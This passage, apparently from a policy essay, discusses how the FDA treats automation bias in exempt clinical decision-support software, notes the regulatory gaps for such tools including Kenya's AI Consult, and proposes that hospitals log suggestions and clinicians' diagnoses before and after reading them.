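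Lawyers describe the FDA's position on automation bias differently. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* says that the FDA's revision removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions as factors in whether software counts as a device. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says that software for time-critical decisions is still a device and that the FDA still warns about over-reliance. They may be describing different parts of the document. Even if the FDA still warns about over-reliance, that warning does not require anyone to measure it.

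Developers don't have to submit exempt software for FDA review, and the rules for reporting device accidents don't apply to it. Kenya's regulator likewise decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Hospitals that use such tools can still collect the necessary data by saving each suggestion, the software version that produced it, and the clinician's diagnoses before and after reading the suggestion.
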